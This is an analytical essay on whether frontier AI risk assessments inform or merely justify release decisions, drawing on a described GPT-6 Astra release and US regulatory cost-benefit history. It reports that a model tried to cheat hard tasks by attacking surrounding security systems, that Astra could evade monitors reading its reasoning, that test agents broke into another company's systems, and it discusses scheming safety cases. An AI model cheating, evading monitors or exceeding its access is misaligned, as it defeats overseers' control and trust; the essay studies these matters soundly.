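# Risk assessments as post hoc justification in frontier AI deployment decisions

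## How frontier developers assess risk and decide on releases

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before releasing a new model, these companies usually write a risk assessment, which describes what harm the model could cause, what they have done to prevent it and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first rules for these assessments in late 2023, and California and the European Union have since required some of the documentation by law.

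A risk assessment informs a release decision if a different result would have led to a different decision (informing use). If executives would have released the model whatever the assessment found, and the document serves to justify their decision, that is ratifying use. It is hard to tell how often each happens because both can produce the same document, and outsiders see that document but not the meeting where the company made the decision.

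### The documents

The rules come from a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which safeguards and decisions its models' capabilities require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For each area, it sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", that call for stronger safeguards. For example, a model that can automate finding and exploiting important software flaws counts as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI commits not to offer such a model to outsiders without strong protections against misuse.

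To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. For example, ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on it, but the model might have seen the answers in its training data, which made the score less informative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that staff therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

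OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff can then order slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, and the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. This is sensible given how crude the tests are, but it leaves a good deal of discretion in moving from a score to a conclusion.

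A safety case is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes evaluations showing that it stayed short of certain red lines, with a margin for a year of expected improvements. According to the paper, showing that a model falls below the thresholds in the company's framework is not enough unless someone also shows that models below those thresholds are safe. OpenAI does not yet claim to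 meet this standard, at least for training runs, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

Developers normally publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), the model's use inside the company, and tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with the next version in November.

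Anthropic also publishes system cards, and has added the risk report, a document on the overall risk from its models. The company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires one every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must state how much risk remains after safeguards for each kind of threat, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It does not publish a risk report with every release.

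### One model from training to release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard order of risk management in other industries. An organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the dangers, analyses how likely and how severe they are, compares the result with the criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. GPT-6 Astra is a useful model to follow through these steps because OpenAI published notices in the weeks before its release as well as on the day.

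The April 2025 framework already classified a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Evaluations began while Astra was still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had also stopped reinforcement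 learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run.

By 1 September, OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, after it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. In the same notice, the company reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and that it now judged those safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave each model very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

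Those are real improvements, but what counted as "sufficient"? The 2025 framework contains detailed safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones, only an instruction to halt development until OpenAI has specified them. OpenAI set out the two dangers that Astra's safeguards had to cover, misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model itself, in the very notice that declared them covered. (The company had by then announced that it would revise the framework.)

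OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with the system card and a summary. The summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and could sometimes evade the monitors reading that reasoning when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the safeguards. OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from tests in which staff instructed the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke rules less often than Sol overall.

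Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company, which can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee then decides. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results in each area and its reasoning, redacted where it thinks necessary. None of the four notices on Astra mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so readers cannot tell from them whether the group recommended what the company did.

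There is some doubt about who writes OpenAI's risk assessments. Its preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists.

### Who advises and who can block

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise on releases but cannot block them. OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit about this: leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. The board of directors can block a release. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse the chief executive's decisions "where necessary", but it does not have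 to approve releases beforehand.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet Californian and European law and looks stricter. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough mitigation. The company must also record why it finds the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. For the details of deployment decisions, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach when it published the newer text in May. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership decides whether to accept any residual risk. The rule can therefore stop a release only if the people who want to release the model agree that it applies, or if the board steps in.

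At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually some outsiders. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Under the policy version in force since July 2026, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. The officer's listed duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so under the written policy the officer's refusal should block a release. The procedures contain no rule for disagreements between the two.

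Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision to go ahead with a model after it has been made. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Both bodies must explicitly approve the risk report, however, when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks. The requirement seems well placed, since a company under competitive pressure would find that argument the easiest to use. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a report, but this does not give it a veto.

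Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold, needs a safety case. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. Required approval is formally a stronger check than a recommendation, but the body that gives it is part of the company that wants to release the model.

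### Internal use, limited access and public release

Developers usually make at least three deployment decisions about a model, each with different risks. When employees use a new model to write code or run experiments, the main worry is that it will act without permission on the company's own systems. Once people outside the company can use it, misuse is also a concern. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for each stage, with sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and defences against both misuse and misalignment for external deployment.

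Internal use generally comes before release and gets less scrutiny. The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy externally, but it covers systems used only inside the company mainly when they are agents that substantially advance the frontier. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation", which must be completed before staff can use a model at all. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

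Developers can give a limited group access to a model before releasing it more widely. OpenAI first released Astra to selected organisations through its Daybreak Access programme and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. An assessment could therefore have had a large effect on who got which parts of Astra, even if it had no effect on whether the model came out in September. Anyone looking for an assessment's influence has to check each decision separately.

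### When an assessment can still change the decision

The Astra evaluations of early August could inform the release decision. The result arrived almost four weeks before the launch, and the framework already attached heavier consequences to it than to the High rating that earlier models had received. Work on the model visibly changed within days. It is less clear whether the evaluations caused everything that followed. That same summer, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI gives that incident as the reason for the two-week training pause. Some of the slowdown would presumably have happened even if Astra had scored badly on every test.

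Under Anthropic's policy, if the company starts using a powerful new model internally just after publishing a risk report, the next report may be six months away. That report must discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given what the company has since learned. An honest, critical report may persuade the company to restrict the model from then on, but it comes too late to inform the decision to start using it. Any assessment that informed that decision must have existed earlier, perhaps as an internal memo that the Responsible Scaling Officer read before approving the model's use. Anthropic may also have to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is significantly riskier than its predecessors, but this period can also start after people are already using the model.

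These two cases are fairly easy to tell apart by date. Dates help much less when staff finish an assessment a week before a launch the company has been planning for months, then send it to an executive who is free to ignore it.

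## How to tell whether an assessment influenced a decision

Whether an assessment informed a decision or ratified it depends on what the executives would have done if the result had been bad. Nobody can observe this directly, because that situation never arose.

Whether an assessment influenced a decision depends on how the company would have responded to bad results that had a real chance of turning up. Without that limit, every assessment could matter in a trivial sense, since almost any company would hold back a model if its own staff showed that it was about to cause a disaster. The test also requires imagining a different result rather than a missing document. Suppose the law forbids release without a published risk assessment. The company then needs the document, but if any document would satisfy the law, whatever it contained, the findings had no influence on the release, and this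 is ratifying use.

Even people with good access to a company can be unable to tell whether an assessment had an effect. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews. The agent's reliability rose by about half a standard deviation over that time, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The researchers had the scores, the log of software changes and the support tickets, but they could not tell whether the evaluations caused the improvement because they had no similar, unevaluated agent for comparison. Outsiders who study a frontier developer usually have far less information.

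### What organisations do with research

Social scientists faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In 1979, Carol Weiss distinguished seven ways policymakers use research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, which AcaWiki summarises.

In the problem-solving model, policymakers agree on a goal, lack information they need, and find or commission a study to help them choose how to achieve it. Safety frameworks assume something like this. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned research to work that way, because several conditions must hold at once. Someone must have the authority to make a well-defined decision that depends on information, and the findings must be clear, reach that person while the question is still open, and not run against strong political interests. She thought the studies with a direct effect mostly influenced "relatively low-level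 narrow-gauge decisions". A frontier release easily meets some of her conditions, since the decision is well defined and staff write the assessment for the person who makes it. It is less likely to meet those on clear findings, timing and interests.

Weiss's political and tactical models both describe ratifying use. In the political model, decision-makers have already taken a position that research is unlikely to change, and they use studies to argue for it. Weiss still saw value in research used this way, because a finding with committed supporters is more likely to make a difference, but she wanted all sides to have access to the research. In the tactical model, the content of the research hardly matters. An agency points out that it is doing research to deflect criticism, or works with well-known researchers for the prestige.

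Weiss's other models involve looser connections between research and decisions. In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research and eventually to applications. She considered this sequence rare in the social sciences. In the interactive model, researchers are one of many groups trying to make sense of a problem, along with journalists, planners, politicians and interest groups. In another model, research is part of a society's wider intellectual life, and current fashions shape both what scholars study and what governments do. In the enlightenment model, which she believed accounts for most of the influence of social research, concepts gradually change how people think about an issue without any single study settling it.

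The counterfactual test will not detect enlightenment when applied to one assessment and one release. An evaluation might not affect the release of the tested model but still strongly influence what executives worry about a year later.

Later writers reduced the list. Alkin and King's *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* describes three broad uses of evaluation findings: instrumental (acting on them), conceptual (thinking differently because of them) and symbolic. It adds process use, the benefit people get from taking part in an evaluation. Informing use is close to instrumental use, and ratifying use is close to symbolic use.

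In a 1981 paper, Martha Feldman and James March asked why organisations gather information they do not use. Organisations, they wrote, often "act first and receive requested information later". Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises their explanations, several of which are mundane. The people who gather information are often not the people who use it, and may care more about volume than relevance. Managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they collect more than they need. Organisations also collect some information to monitor the business, and it becomes relevant only when something goes wrong. People who want a particular outcome supply slanted information, which readers learn to discount.

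Their deeper explanation is that information symbolises rational choice, which organisations value. A manager who has gathered a lot of information appears rational, whether or not it affected the decision. A long system card could reassure regulators, customers and employees in the same way. The people involved need not be cynical, since they may simply regard a thorough report as part of doing their job properly.

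### What a test is worth

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions. Testers may fail to detect a capability or misunderstand what it means, and executives may override an accurate result because of other priorities. Decision theory can quantify how much value an evaluation loses in these ways.

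The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision in the light of a result. To calculate it, take each possible result, find the best action given that result, and weight the value of that action by the probability of the result. Then subtract the value of the best action without any result:

Value of information = Σ P(result) × (value of the best action given that result) − (value of the best action with no result)

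A hypothetical developer has 1,000 models, of which 20 (2%) are dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth +10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −200, and holding a model back is worth 0. Without a test, the developer does best by releasing everything, which yields 980 × 10 − 20 × 200 = 5,800, or 5.8 per model.

A test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would flag 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and clear 4 dangerous models and 882 safe ones. If the developer holds back every flagged model, it gains 8,820 from the safe models it releases and loses 800 from the dangerous ones. That averages 8.02 per model across all 1,000 models, which is 2.22 more than without the test.

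If the developer releases every model whatever the test shows, the test adds nothing, and the developer has still paid for it. Zhang and Esposito prove the equivalent result for repairs, where the net value of evaluation is minus its cost if a firm fixes its repair schedule in advance. If the developer overrides three flags in four, chosen at random, the test adds a quarter of 2.22, or 0.555.

An executive who overrides a flag will usually seem to have shown good judgement, because 98 of the 114 flagged models, or about six in seven, are safe. A company could therefore build up years of experience that seems to show its tests are too cautious. Overriding flags is still a bad policy, because releasing an unsafe model does so much harm.

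A test can also be worthless when no one has behaved badly. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) describes a planner who must choose between a message that stresses safety and one that stresses efficacy. Information about the audience has value there only because it changes which message is best in one of two situations. If the safety message were best in both, even perfectly accurate information would be worth nothing. The test is also worthless to the invented developer if dangerous models are rare enough. With the payoffs above, if fewer than about 0.6% of models are dangerous, the developer does better on average by releasing even a flagged model. Zhang and Esposito add the case of a firm that can fix everything at no cost, and so doesn't need to know what is broken. A developer that put its strongest safeguards on every model, whatever the tests found, would be in much the same position.

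This makes some disputes harder to settle than they look. Suppose the company thinks 0.5% of its models are dangerous and a critic thinks 2% are. Even if they agree about the accuracy of the test and how bad a disaster would be, the critic will still think the company is ignoring its own warnings.

### What an outsider learns from a favourable report

Someone outside the invented company sees only that it has published a favourable report and released the model. Before the report, the chance that the model was dangerous was 2%. If the company releases only models that pass the test, this model is one of the 886 that passed. Four of those are dangerous, so the chance falls to about 0.45%.

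Suppose instead that staff rework three in four flagged results into favourable ones, perhaps by narrowing the question or finding fault with the test. The favourable reports then cover about 971 models, 16 of them dangerous, so a model with a favourable report has about a 1.6% chance of being dangerous. If every model gets a favourable report, the report tells the reader nothing about whether a model is dangerous.

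| What happens to flagged models | What the test adds to the company's decisions | Chance of danger after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back all of them | 2.22 | about 0.45% |
| Staff rework three in four, and the company releases those | 0.555 | about 1.6% |
| Staff rework all of them, and the company releases them | 0 | 2% |

The wording of the report could be identical in all three cases. A reader who considers the first and last companies equally likely should estimate about 1.3%, which is not much better than 2%. A longer or better-written report helps only if it contains evidence of how the company treats bad results.

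Overriding a result also affects the reader differently from hiding it. If the company releases a flagged model and publishes the flag, the reader learns that the model has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. The company has made a poor decision, but customers and regulators have the information they need to respond.

### Signs that outsiders can look for

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Boswell (2008) proposed ways to tell how a government body uses research. If officials use it instrumentally, she expects them to take a close interest in it, choose topics where they want to improve their results, and have no particular wish to publicise it. In legitimising use, which shows that the body consults experts, she expects researchers and decision-makers to have looser ties and the body to publicise the work widely. In substantiating use, which supports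 a specific position, she expects officials to choose topics and findings that fit the dispute and publicise them selectively.

Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, concludes that governments will be keenest to talk about research where it had the least effect on the substance of policy. In her study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission, she judged that much, and probably most, of the research policymakers used served to legitimise or substantiate. She warned that this may not hold in more technical fields, so we can't assume the same proportion for AI. Publicity is also a weak sign that a frontier developer's assessment had little influence, because laws and the developer's own policies require it to publish a good deal anyway.

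Another part of Boswell's theory fits developers better. Organisations can earn trust through results if their effects are visible, but those far removed from their effects must rely on what they say and decide. People can easily judge a developer's products, but they can't see the catastrophes that its safeguards prevented. We would therefore expect its safety documents to be more symbolic than, say, its tests of whether the model writes good code.

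For a particular release, the order of events is the easiest thing to check. Dates can show that an assessment came too late to have influenced the decision, but not that an earlier one did influence it, since executives may make up their minds months before the formal decision. A report published after launch may have circulated as a draft beforehand, so its publication date alone doesn't show that it came too late.

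An assessment is more likely to have influenced a decision if the company said, before anyone knew the results, which results would lead to which decision. Suppose a company has announced that it will not give the public access to a model that scores above 50%, and its model scores 40%. There is then some reason to think that a score of 60% would have changed the decision. Such a rule is the closest an outsider can get to a written record of what the company would have done with a different result. But the company can drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient, word it too loosely to bind anyone, or set the threshold higher than any model it plans to build could reach. A rule deserves much more trust once the company has followed it to its own disadvantage.

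Adverse findings in a published report, such as OpenAI's admission that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, are evidence that the report is honest, but they do not show that anyone acted on them. A company can publish bad news and still release the model exactly as planned. A report without adverse findings does not prove much either, since the model may be safe or the findings may have been left out.

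Changes to safeguards are evidence that an assessment influenced a decision, especially when they closely match a finding. If testers discover that a model gives useful help with one kind of attack, and the company then blocks that help, the finding probably caused the change. A general tightening of safeguards is weaker evidence, because engineers may have already planned it or another event may have prompted it, as the break-in at Hugging Face prompted OpenAI's training pause. Even a close match shows only that the assessment affected the terms of release. Executives committed to a release date may accept only the fixes that staff can finish in time.

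Another sign is how staff treated surprising results. Careful testers rerun strange results, but if they rerun only the bad ones, they give the model extra chances to pass. In the example, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing one test. If staff allow up to three attempts and count any pass, and the errors are independent, its chance rises to 49%. This can happen even if each test is sound. To detect it, an outsider would need a log of every test that staff ran, including the ones they abandoned, and developers seldom publish one. Without the log, an outsider can sometimes tell from the report whether staff questioned the method as hard when a score was lower than expected as when it was higher.

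### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a favourable result may be correct. The hypothetical developer that follows its test results still publishes favourable reports on 886 of 1,000 models and releases all 886. One favourable report followed by a release is therefore almost no evidence that the assessment was used to ratify a decision already made, and a short run of them is only slightly stronger evidence.

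Suppose a company has assessed 20 models and released all of them. If it had a constant chance *s* of stopping each model, the probability of seeing no stops would be (1 − *s*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 14%. The record is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a company that stops up to about one model in seven. The obedient developer in the example stops 11.4% of its models and would still release 20 in a row about 9% of the time. A company that never stops a model would do so every time, so the record favors that explanation over the obedient one by a factor of about 11. Whether that is enough depends on how plausible the two explanations were to begin with.

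Real records are even weaker evidence. The calculation treats the 20 decisions as independent, but successive models from one company share designers, safeguards and often tests, so 20 launches provide less information than 20 independent trials. A list of releases also omits any model the company stopped, and the public may never hear of such a model. Even with complete records of independent decisions, it would take 59 models without a stop to bring the upper limit below 5%. A count of stops also misses any models the company delayed or restricted instead.

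A second objection is that developers may fix problems before the formal assessment because they know it is coming. They run similar tests early, retrain the model and add safeguards, leaving the official testers little to find. The official result then changes nothing, even though developers may have changed a great deal in anticipation of it. Alkin and King's concept of process use leaves room for such benefits. To capture them, one has to move the counterfactual back several months and ask what staff would have done with the model if no assessment had been planned. The evidence would be records of early test results, the fixes that followed and what those fixes cost.

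This is a good objection, but it depends on a bad result having consequences, which its defenders may find hard to establish. The prospect of an assessment gives staff a reason to fix things only if a bad result would lead to a delay or at least public embarrassment. If everyone at the company knows that the report will be favourable and that the release will go ahead, staff have no such reason. Engineers who fix a danger out of conscience would do so without the assessment. An appeal to early fixes also requires evidence that staff reduced the danger and did not merely train the model to do well on the tests.

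The third objection is that a document can be useful even if it only ratifies a decision, because it gives other people something to check. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Six people outside the company spent about a day a week for three months reviewing it, and published the outcome as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They also read the company's safety framework and the document it had published with the model, but still could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

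The reviewers still found serious problems. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops people who are less stealthy. The reviewers responded with examples of accidents, in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. If one careless change can get past ordinary controls and do that much damage, a model might not need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm.

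The reviewers could find the weakness in DeepMind's argument because DeepMind had laid it out step by step. A company that only wanted to justify a release could have published something vaguer. But the reviewers had no hazard analysis from DeepMind and no clear account of which employees would use the model and for what. Their review appeared in April 2026, too late to affect the decision about Gemini 2.5, though DeepMind could still use it when assessing later models.

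## Analysis that begins after the choice: evidence from US regulation

US federal agencies have had to formally assess the costs and benefits of each major new rule since 1981, when President Reagan ordered them to do so. Researchers have since scored hundreds of these assessments, interviewed the economists who write them and traced how individual rules came about. AI developers have published risk assessments for only a few years, so regulation offers a much longer record of how organisations treat analysis they have to produce.

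### How agencies write rules

A regulatory impact analysis describes the problem an agency wants to solve, the possible solutions, and what each would cost and achieve. The Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis* treats it as a framework for making decisions, which assumes that the agency has not yet decided.

An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993 requires agencies to do the fullest analysis for "economically significant" rules, mainly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Ellig (2016), in *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, counted 14,795 proposed rules between 2008 and 2013, of which about 2% were economically significant.

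The agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reports that OIRA reviewed 600 rules in 2006, taking 56 days on average. It accepted 27% unchanged and 69% with changes. Agencies withdrew the other 4% or had submitted them improperly. OIRA therefore seldom stopped a rule, and the figures do not show how many of the changes had anything to do with economics. After this review, the agency publishes the proposal and the analysis, takes public comments, and issues a final rule that opponents can challenge in court.

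Williams (2008) argues in *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies* that the sensible order is to define the problem, list the options, gather evidence to compare them, and then decide. Often the decision comes first, and sometimes Congress makes it. A 2008 law required the Department of Agriculture to inspect catfish processing plants, although the department's own risk assessment found only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that catfish might have caused. The department still had to write an impact analysis. Ellig describes how it assumed that catfish carry salmonella as often as chickens do, and so predicted that inspections would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish.

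The law can also make the analysis irrelevant. The Clean Air Act bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering costs when it sets its main health standards for air quality. EPA has prepared cost-benefit analyses of those standards anyway, at considerable expense, because a presidential order requires them.

In other cases the agency itself has already chosen. The staff responsible for a rule may settle on one option early and see any other as a threat to how they have always worked. Lawyers like to repeat what has survived in court, and political appointees want to finish something before they leave office. By the time the economists start, their colleagues may have spent months drafting a rule around a single option.

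### What agency economists report

Williams had spent more than 25 years as a government economist, much of it at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when he interviewed about a dozen senior economists from seven agencies and departments. He asked each of them to rate how much influence economic analysis had on their agency's rules, from 1 (almost none) to 10 (a great deal, regularly). The twelve ratings he lists average 5.5, and the economists thought the right figure would be about 8. (Williams himself gives rounder averages of 5 and 7.5.)

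Answers varied widely around the average, from 2 to 10. Economists working under laws that require their agency to consider costs reported about as much influence as they wanted. Others thought their work hardly mattered. One said that officials had already decided and that the analysis was there to "put a nice neat packaging on it". Another described a small group that made the decisions while everyone else did "paperwork around those decisions". Most had felt pressure to make an analysis fit a decision, though all of them called it subtle.

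The economists were not a random sample, and they may have exaggerated their own importance out of pride or understated it out of frustration. But they had seen the drafts and attended the meetings, which outside researchers had not.

Williams describes more open pressure in his own case, an FDA rule that would make seafood processors identify and control hazards in their plants. The official drafting the rule told him it would probably bring no health benefits, because its main purpose was to stop Congress from giving the seafood programme to the Department of Agriculture. When the costs came out at about ten times the benefits, managers pressed Williams to change the numbers, and he was told not to come back to work unless he agreed. He gave in. The office in charge of the rule supplied lower cost estimates, and he could keep his own only as an upper bound. Managers got new benefit estimates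 from two scientists, one about to retire and the other from a different agency and unfamiliar with the details. They estimated that the rule would halve illness from seafood. The White House then told sceptical reviewers in the budget office to back off.

Williams is the only source for much of this account, but it does not flatter him. The rule's purpose did not depend on its health benefits, so no honest estimate of them could have changed the decision. Someone who read only the published analysis would have been unlikely to discover this.

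### The Clean Air Interstate Rule

An analysis can also have no effect on a decision even if nobody alters its numbers. In 2005, EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which required power plants in the eastern United States to cut sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by 60 to 70%. The Bush administration had already asked Congress for similar cuts in its Clear Skies bill, so the agency had a broad design well before it finished analysing the rule.

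EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Clean Air Interstate Rule* compared the costs and benefits the agency expected in 2010 and 2015. The costs ran into billions of dollars a year, and the benefits reached nearly $100 billion. Even if EPA had overstated the benefits several times over, they would still have justified the rule. Comparing the rule with no rule therefore had almost no value of information, because no plausible result would have favoured doing nothing.

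How strict to make the rule was a much more open question. Answering it requires comparing the rule with stricter and looser versions, because the whole rule can have a good ratio of benefits to costs even if the last few tons of pollution cost far more to remove than the first. An agency that has already chosen its version has little reason to look hard at the others, and a finding that a stricter one would do more good could embarrass the agency.

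In 2009, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner raised the concern that an agency's impact analysis might serve mainly to promote its decision instead of scrutinising it. Critics had usually complained that impact analyses let the White House meddle in agencies' decisions or gave conservative economists a way to delay rules. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* lists Wagner's study among several that found that the analyses had little influence on decisions.

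Despite the rule's huge estimated benefits, the D.C. Circuit found "more than several fatal flaws" in it and struck down the whole rule in *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). That December, the judges agreed to leave it in force until EPA replaced it. The case is good evidence that an expensive, quantitative analysis can miss the questions that matter. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary rules, where costs and benefits are closer and an honest analysis could more easily come out for or against the rule.

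### Evidence from many rules

If analysis regularly improved decisions, we should see some trace of it in the rules themselves. Hahn and Tetlock reviewed the research and found "no strong support" for a significant general impact, though they thought analysis had helped in particular cases.

Their most direct evidence comes from the economist Scott Farrow, who studied 69 regulations that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the rest, although reviewers who used economic analysis to weed out bad rules should have rejected the most expensive ones. Final rules also cost no less per life saved than proposed ones, and there was no improvement over time.

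This is a fair test of one kind of influence, but a small effect would be hard to see in 69 rules. The study also could not count the rules that agencies never proposed because they expected the analysis to look bad. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent effect could be the most important benefit. Williams called their overall verdict premature, because economists make many of their changes in private, before anyone publishes a draft.

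Hahn and Tetlock also looked at 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had estimated substantial costs and benefits in dollars. On those estimates, 14 of the rules probably had costs that exceeded their benefits, by a total of about $2.8 billion a year. The agencies issued them anyway, which suggests that the analysis lacked influence, although Congress may have required some of the rules and some benefits are hard to price. The finding is also mildly reassuring about the agencies' honesty. If they always adjusted their numbers to suit the decision, very few published analyses would probably count against the rule they accompanied, but about one in seven did.

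Ellig and McLaughlin (2012), in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, had a team of nine score the analyses for economically significant rules from 2008. The team gave each analysis 0 to 5 on criteria drawn from the government's own instructions. The Mercatus Center (2011) reported an average score of about 27 out of 60 for both 2008 and 2009, and the best analysis of 2008 earned 43.

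Ellig later extended the project to 130 rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. He graded the analysis that came with each proposal rather than the final version, because a final analysis is "more likely to simply justify whatever decisions the agency has made". Only 25 of the 130 analyses considered a wide range of alternatives, and 39 compared the net benefits of alternatives reasonably thoroughly. Most were therefore poorly suited to helping an agency choose, since economists who are given only one serious option can at most endorse or reject it.

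The scorers also checked whether agencies explained how they had used the analysis. For 29 rules (22%), the agency gave a reasonably thorough account of how some part of the analysis had affected a major decision. For 77 rules (59%), the agency probably gave little or no explanation. Ellig says that it gave none, but his chart includes scores of 2 in this group, and a 2 meant "some relevant discussion".

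### Rules that analysis changed

The best evidence that analysis can change a regulatory decision comes from EPA's work on leaded petrol. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to scrap a rule that made refiners reduce the lead in petrol. EPA's first analysis found that the benefits of cutting lead far exceeded the costs, so the agency quickly organised a more detailed one. The second analysis put the costs of a tighter limit at under $2 billion and the benefits far higher, mostly because less lead in the blood meant lower blood pressure in adults. In 1985, EPA adopted a much stricter limit than the one the administration had inherited. EPA's economists also calculated that refiners could save about $200 million if they could bank credits for early reductions.

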